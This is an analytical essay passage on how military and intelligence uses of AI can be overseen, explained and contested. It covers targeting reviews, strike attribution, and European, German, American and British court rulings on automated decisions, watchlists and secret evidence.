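In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argues for limiting models to narrow uses in which operators have a good intuition of what the result should be and can second-guess the system. This works when a model draws a box around a lorry in an image, but it works badly for a score that combines years of phone records, because nobody has an intuition about what that score should be.

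A second source is a stronger check if it is independent and recent. At Minab, new imagery or the school's website would have been a second source, but returning to the same database was not, no matter how often reviewers did it.

Agencies rely most heavily on a person to confirm what the system detects. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said during the Iran campaign that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Time is part of the problem. The Army has aimed for small teams using Maven to handle 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. That may be enough time to reject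 a tractor wrongly marked as a target, but not to find out that a wall was built in 2015.

Users can also reject a tool altogether. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a pilot in a DARPA test who switched off an AI assistant before it could help. An agency that counts only the outputs its staff accept or correct will miss this kind of disagreement.

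### Recording whether a model took part

The military's statements sometimes leave it unclear whether a model contributed to a strike. On 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked sites in Iraq and Syria, and a young man named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi died. Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped find targets for the strikes. But when Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a military spokesperson said an internal investigation had found no indication that AI was used in the targeting.

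Both statements could be true. The software may have found only the other targets, or it may have flagged this site before the steps that the investigators examined. The same uncertainty affects any attempt to count AI's errors, because investigators who do not know that software flagged the target first will record the mistake as purely human. The NGA's label for machine-generated products could supply the missing record, but only if the databases and military platforms that receive a detection keep the label.

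## Court rulings and oversight reviews

Military investigators can search their own files for signs that a model took part in a decision, but Karim Haddad, the traveller whose records were merged with a suspect's by software, knows only that an airline will not let him board. A model's output can also contribute to a refused visa, surveillance or detention. Courts in Europe and the United States have ruled on what a government must tell people affected by such decisions. Most of the cases concern police, border officers or watchlists compiled by people, so applying the rulings to intelligence agencies' models requires some inference.

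### What a person needs to contest an output

| Need | In Haddad's case | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "You are on the list" | He can't tell a ban from an airline's mistake |
| Gist of the reasons | "We believe you met a banned group in Hamburg in March" | He has to guess what to deny |
| Data used | The flight and birth date attached to his name | He can't show that another man took the flight |
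| Someone able to overturn the result | A judge who can order a correction in every database that received the match | He proves his point and is stopped again at the next airport |

Haddad could use all of this without knowing how the matching software works. But if the software supplied the only reason to suspect him, the agency can't give him the gist until it finds out what the software relied on.

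### Air passengers and self-learning systems

An EU directive requires airlines to send booking data, called passenger name records, to a police unit in each country. The unit's software compares the data with watchlists and with pre-determined criteria, such as suspicious travel patterns. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The court noted that the software was often wrong, with human reviewers rejecting its matches for at least five of every six people flagged in 2018 and 2019. A person must therefore review every match before the unit passes it on, and authorities must give that person's conclusion priority over the software's result. The criteria must also take account of circumstances that point to innocence.

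The court ruled out self-learning systems for this task. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and criteria are not pre-determined if a system can change them or their weights without human review. The court added that such technology is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program flagged a passenger. Human review could then become pointless, and the passenger could lose the right to an effective remedy in court.

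These reasons do not cover exactly the same systems. If a police unit trains, tests and then freezes a neural network, the network no longer changes its own criteria, so the first reason arguably doesn't exclude it. If it is still a black box, though, the second reason counts against it. The court did not say which reason would prevail, or whether a faithful post-hoc explanation would be enough to permit such a network.

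Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to sue, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. If a passenger sues, both the judge and the passenger must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including how the programs operate, but the passenger's access can be limited where there is a threat to state security. In the cases closest to intelligence work, the judge may therefore be the only one to receive the full explanation.

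The ruling concerns police work against terrorism and serious crime. The court held that countries may not let intelligence services process this passenger data for purposes outside the directive's list. The ruling limits one source of data but does not regulate the models an agency runs on its own intercepts. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

### Explaining an automated refusal

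An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month telephone contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case (C-203/22), *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data were used and how. The court found that handing over the algorithm is not enough, but that it could be appropriate to give a counterfactual explanation, which says how far different data would have changed the result.

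The words "actually applied" seem to require an explanation that is faithful, not just plausible, but the press release does not discuss how to test for faithfulness.

A company that cites trade secrets must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law must not automatically deny access when a trade secret is involved. The same procedure could work for intelligence secrets, but the ruling interprets the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which does not cover states' national security activities. An agency would also object that a real suspect could use a counterfactual to learn how to stay below the threshold.

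### German police and complex software

Germany's Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) held in *Automated data analysis* (2023) that the states of Hesse and Hamburg had set too low a threshold for police to analyse data automatically as a precaution against crime, rather than to avert a particular danger. Police in Hesse use Palantir's Gotham software, under the name hessenDATA, to search across their databases. At the time of the court's hearing, they used it in about 14,000 cases a year, some 12,000 of them precautionary.

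The judges reasoned that the harder it is to check the connections that software makes, the more serious the intrusion and the stronger the justification the police need. Police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards. If legislators want to allow data analysis before there is any identifiable danger, they must explicitly exclude such systems. The court recognised that conventional software can also be too complex for its users, or the people it affects, to follow.

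It called a written justification in each case essential for effective oversight. The justification must state why police are analysing certain datasets to prevent certain crimes, but not why the software connected Haddad to a suspect. At 15 minutes each, justifying all 14,000 uses would take 3,500 hours, or about two full-time jobs, so the workload is a weak objection to the requirement.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht also addressed the problem that people usually do not know that police have analysed their data. They therefore rarely sue, and courts get few chances to clarify the rules. To compensate, the authorities must document and publish the general criteria they apply, so that data protection officers can compare those criteria with what police do.

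The judgment leaves open which safeguards would be sufficient for AI, because the complainants had not argued that point in enough detail. The judgment applies to police, but when the judges discussed algorithms that are hard to scrutinise, they cited their earlier decision on foreign surveillance by an intelligence service. German intelligence agencies would therefore be unwise to assume that the reasoning applies only to police.

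### What the EU AI Act excludes

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and be based on a system that the act classes as high-risk. Many systems used in policing, asylum and border control are classed this way.

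The act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. If border police use the same matching software on visa applicants, the act can cover that use. Even then, other EU or national laws may restrict the right to an explanation. A provider can also argue that a system is not high-risk because it only performs a preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people.

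Suppose a border system flags Haddad and an officer refuses him a visa. He may have a right to an explanation, but if the flag came from an intelligence agency's secret warning, the explanation would probably stop at the warning and not cover the model that led to it.

### Reasons for a place on the No Fly List

American courts have confronted secrecy more directly in lawsuits over the No Fly List, which bars people from flights to, from, within or over the United States. Government agencies nominate people for the list, and the rulings do not describe any role for a model. The standard for listing someone is reasonable suspicion that the person poses a threat of terrorism, and that suspicion must rest on "articulable" information. A model score alone would fit that standard poorly because it is not a fact about what the person did.

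Before 2015, officials answered complaints with letters that neither confirmed nor denied that a traveller was on the No Fly List. If the traveller went to court, the government gave its file to the judge but not to the traveller. One plaintiff, a Marine Corps veteran named Ayman Latif, could not fly home from Egypt and lost disability benefits of $899 a month because he could not attend medical evaluations. Brown (2014), in *Latif et al v. United States Department of Justice et al*, ruled that the procedure violated the constitutional right to due process. The judge wrote that because the standard of suspicion was so low and travellers were not told the reasons, simple factual errors would probably go uncorrected even when the traveller could easily explain them.

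The government then told several of the plaintiffs that they were not on the list. It introduced a procedure under which it tells citizens and permanent residents whether they are listed and may offer reasons, according to the ACLU's *Kashem et al v. Barr et al*. Four plaintiffs stayed on the list. The government gave three of them fairly detailed allegations, including that one had admitted to weapons training in Somalia. It told the fourth only that it had concerns about the nature and purpose of a 2010 trip to Yemen, and showed the rest of its case to the judge alone.

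Fisher (2019), in *Kashem v. Barr*, set out when the government may withhold a reason. Listed people are presumptively entitled to all the reasons and to the original evidence, including evidence in their favour. The government may withhold a reason only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The reason is classified and truly concerns national security.
2. No substitute is possible without unduly endangering national security, such as an unclassified summary or disclosure to a lawyer with a security clearance.

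The appeals court nevertheless upheld the procedures the four men had received, finding them adequate in their case or any error harmless. The ACLU, which represented the men, argues that the new procedure still denies people meaningful notice, evidence and a hearing. The sentence about Yemen illustrates the disagreement. Haddad would know exactly what to disprove if he had never been there, but if he had gone to visit an aunt, he would still not know which meeting or phone call had looked suspicious.

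The government can also take someone off the No Fly List without explaining why they were on it. Yonas Fikre says that FBI agents offered to help him get off the list if he informed on members of his mosque, and that he refused. The government removed him in 2016 and argued that this ended his lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the government had not shown that it would not list him again for similar conduct. The Court let the case continue but did not decide whether Fikre was owed reasons. Still, the ruling makes it harder for the government to avoid explaining a listing by cancelling it.

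### Closed hearings, gists and state secrets

In a closed hearing, a judge considers secret evidence without the affected person present. British courts can use a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who challenges the evidence on that person's behalf but usually cannot discuss it with them after seeing it. The person may receive a gist, a summary that omits the secret details.

How much a gist must contain depends on what is at stake. *AF (No 3)* (2009) concerned control orders, which severely restricted people's movements and contacts. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, required the government to tell people under these orders enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions. In *Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court did not require this for an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination.

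Haddad could not instruct anyone on the basis of a gist that contained only "software gave you a high score". He would need to know the main facts behind the score, so the first of these rulings could in effect require an explanation of a model's output. The special advocate would also need more than the agency's description of the model, such as a rerun of the match without the disputed flight.

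The American state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit altogether, and if the case can't proceed without that evidence, the judge dismisses it. On this ground, American courts dismissed Khaled el-Masri's lawsuit over his mistaken detention by the CIA. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights, ruling in his case against Macedonia, found his account established beyond reasonable doubt.

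The government also invoked the privilege against Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford whom police arrested at San Francisco airport in 2005. After years of litigation, a judge found in 2014 that an FBI agent had put Ibrahim on the No Fly List by misreading a form and ticking the wrong boxes. To find this mistake, the court needed the form and the agent's testimony, not an explanation of a model, but the government had resisted disclosing the facts.

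Fisher wrote that judges should review claims of secrecy thoroughly and critically, and repeated an earlier warning that merely saying "national security" is not enough. Such review is easier when the file contains a form with ticked boxes than when it contains a neural network's weights.

### Cases that never reach a court

Suppose border officers wrongly stop 100 people because of a matching system. Perhaps 20 learn that a match was the reason, five find a lawyer, and two obtain a judgment. The two judgments may establish in detail what went wrong, but readers can't learn from them how many others the system misidentified or how often it was right. There may be few lawsuits because the system is accurate, or because almost nobody knows about it.

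Lawsuits also don't reveal the suspects whom a model failed to flag, because those people have no reason to sue. When a lawsuit does expose an error, it doesn't show whether a better explanation would have prevented the error.

### What reviewers asked for and received

Overseers can examine cases that nobody has complained about. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, for example, asked the border agency to justify how it selects air passengers for closer scrutiny. As in the European case, officials chose the indicators themselves, but the border agency could not consistently show why those indicators pointed to a threat, and reviewers could not verify from its records that all its selections were lawful. Readable criteria are of limited use to reviewers without a record of why they were chosen. The review agency has since begun a wider study of how Canada's security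 agencies use and govern AI.

The U.S. Justice Department's inspector general reported in December 2024 that the FBI had difficulty telling whether software it had bought contained AI. An agency with this difficulty cannot give an overseer a complete list of its models, let alone explain their outputs.

Dutch law gives the intelligence services a duty of care for the quality of their data processing, including the algorithms and models they use. *To Know What You Do Not Know* (Van Gerwen, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 report in which the Dutch review committee, the CTIVD, found that the services had not sufficiently implemented this duty when intercepting cable traffic. The finding concerns the services' internal controls, not whether anyone could explain a particular output. It shows that a reviewer with legal access can find weaknesses without a lawsuit.

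In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects the intelligence agencies but relies heavily on what they disclose. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner about serious problems with how it stored personal data, which some of its senior staff had known about for years. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal later ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully. The case was not about AI, but inspectors could as easily go years without learning about a model.

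In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, the campaign group Privacy International examines how British agencies use AI and what rules apply to them. The group had to piece together its answers from leaks, procurement notices and public statements. It concludes that the agencies use AI almost entirely in secret, probably for purposes that include mapping relationships, predicting movements and identifying targets, though it presents much of its account of these uses as inference. It also finds that British governments continue to exempt the agencies from many rules. The group's difficulty in getting answers is good evidence of secrecy towards the public, but not of what inspectors receive in private.

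### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that agencies are placing one black box inside another. Because of secrecy, the public already cannot see how agencies make decisions and relies on people with access, such as agency lawyers, inspectors general and congressional committees. If an agency uses an opaque model, these people may also be unable to tell whether a decision was lawful and well founded. Deeks has proposed regulating the riskiest uses somewhat like covert action, which American law requires the president to approve and report to Congress.

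One reply is that officials' reasoning is also opaque, and that a model is in some ways easier to examine because overseers can have it validated and rerun with altered inputs. But overseers can do this only if they know the model exists, and the FBI's difficulty casts doubt on whether they do.

Another objection is that secrecy causes most of the harm. Before 2015, the government did not disclose its reasons for No Fly listings. An interpretable model would not have helped Ibrahim while the government was withholding the facts. Requiring the government to disclose the gist of its reasons would help people in that position more than any advance in explanation methods.

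Deeks's concern becomes more serious once a judge can read the secret evidence. The judge may notice a wrong birth date in the file on Haddad, or a flight that Haddad could not have taken. But if the file contains only a score, the judge cannot check it unless the agency kept the underlying records and can rerun the model.
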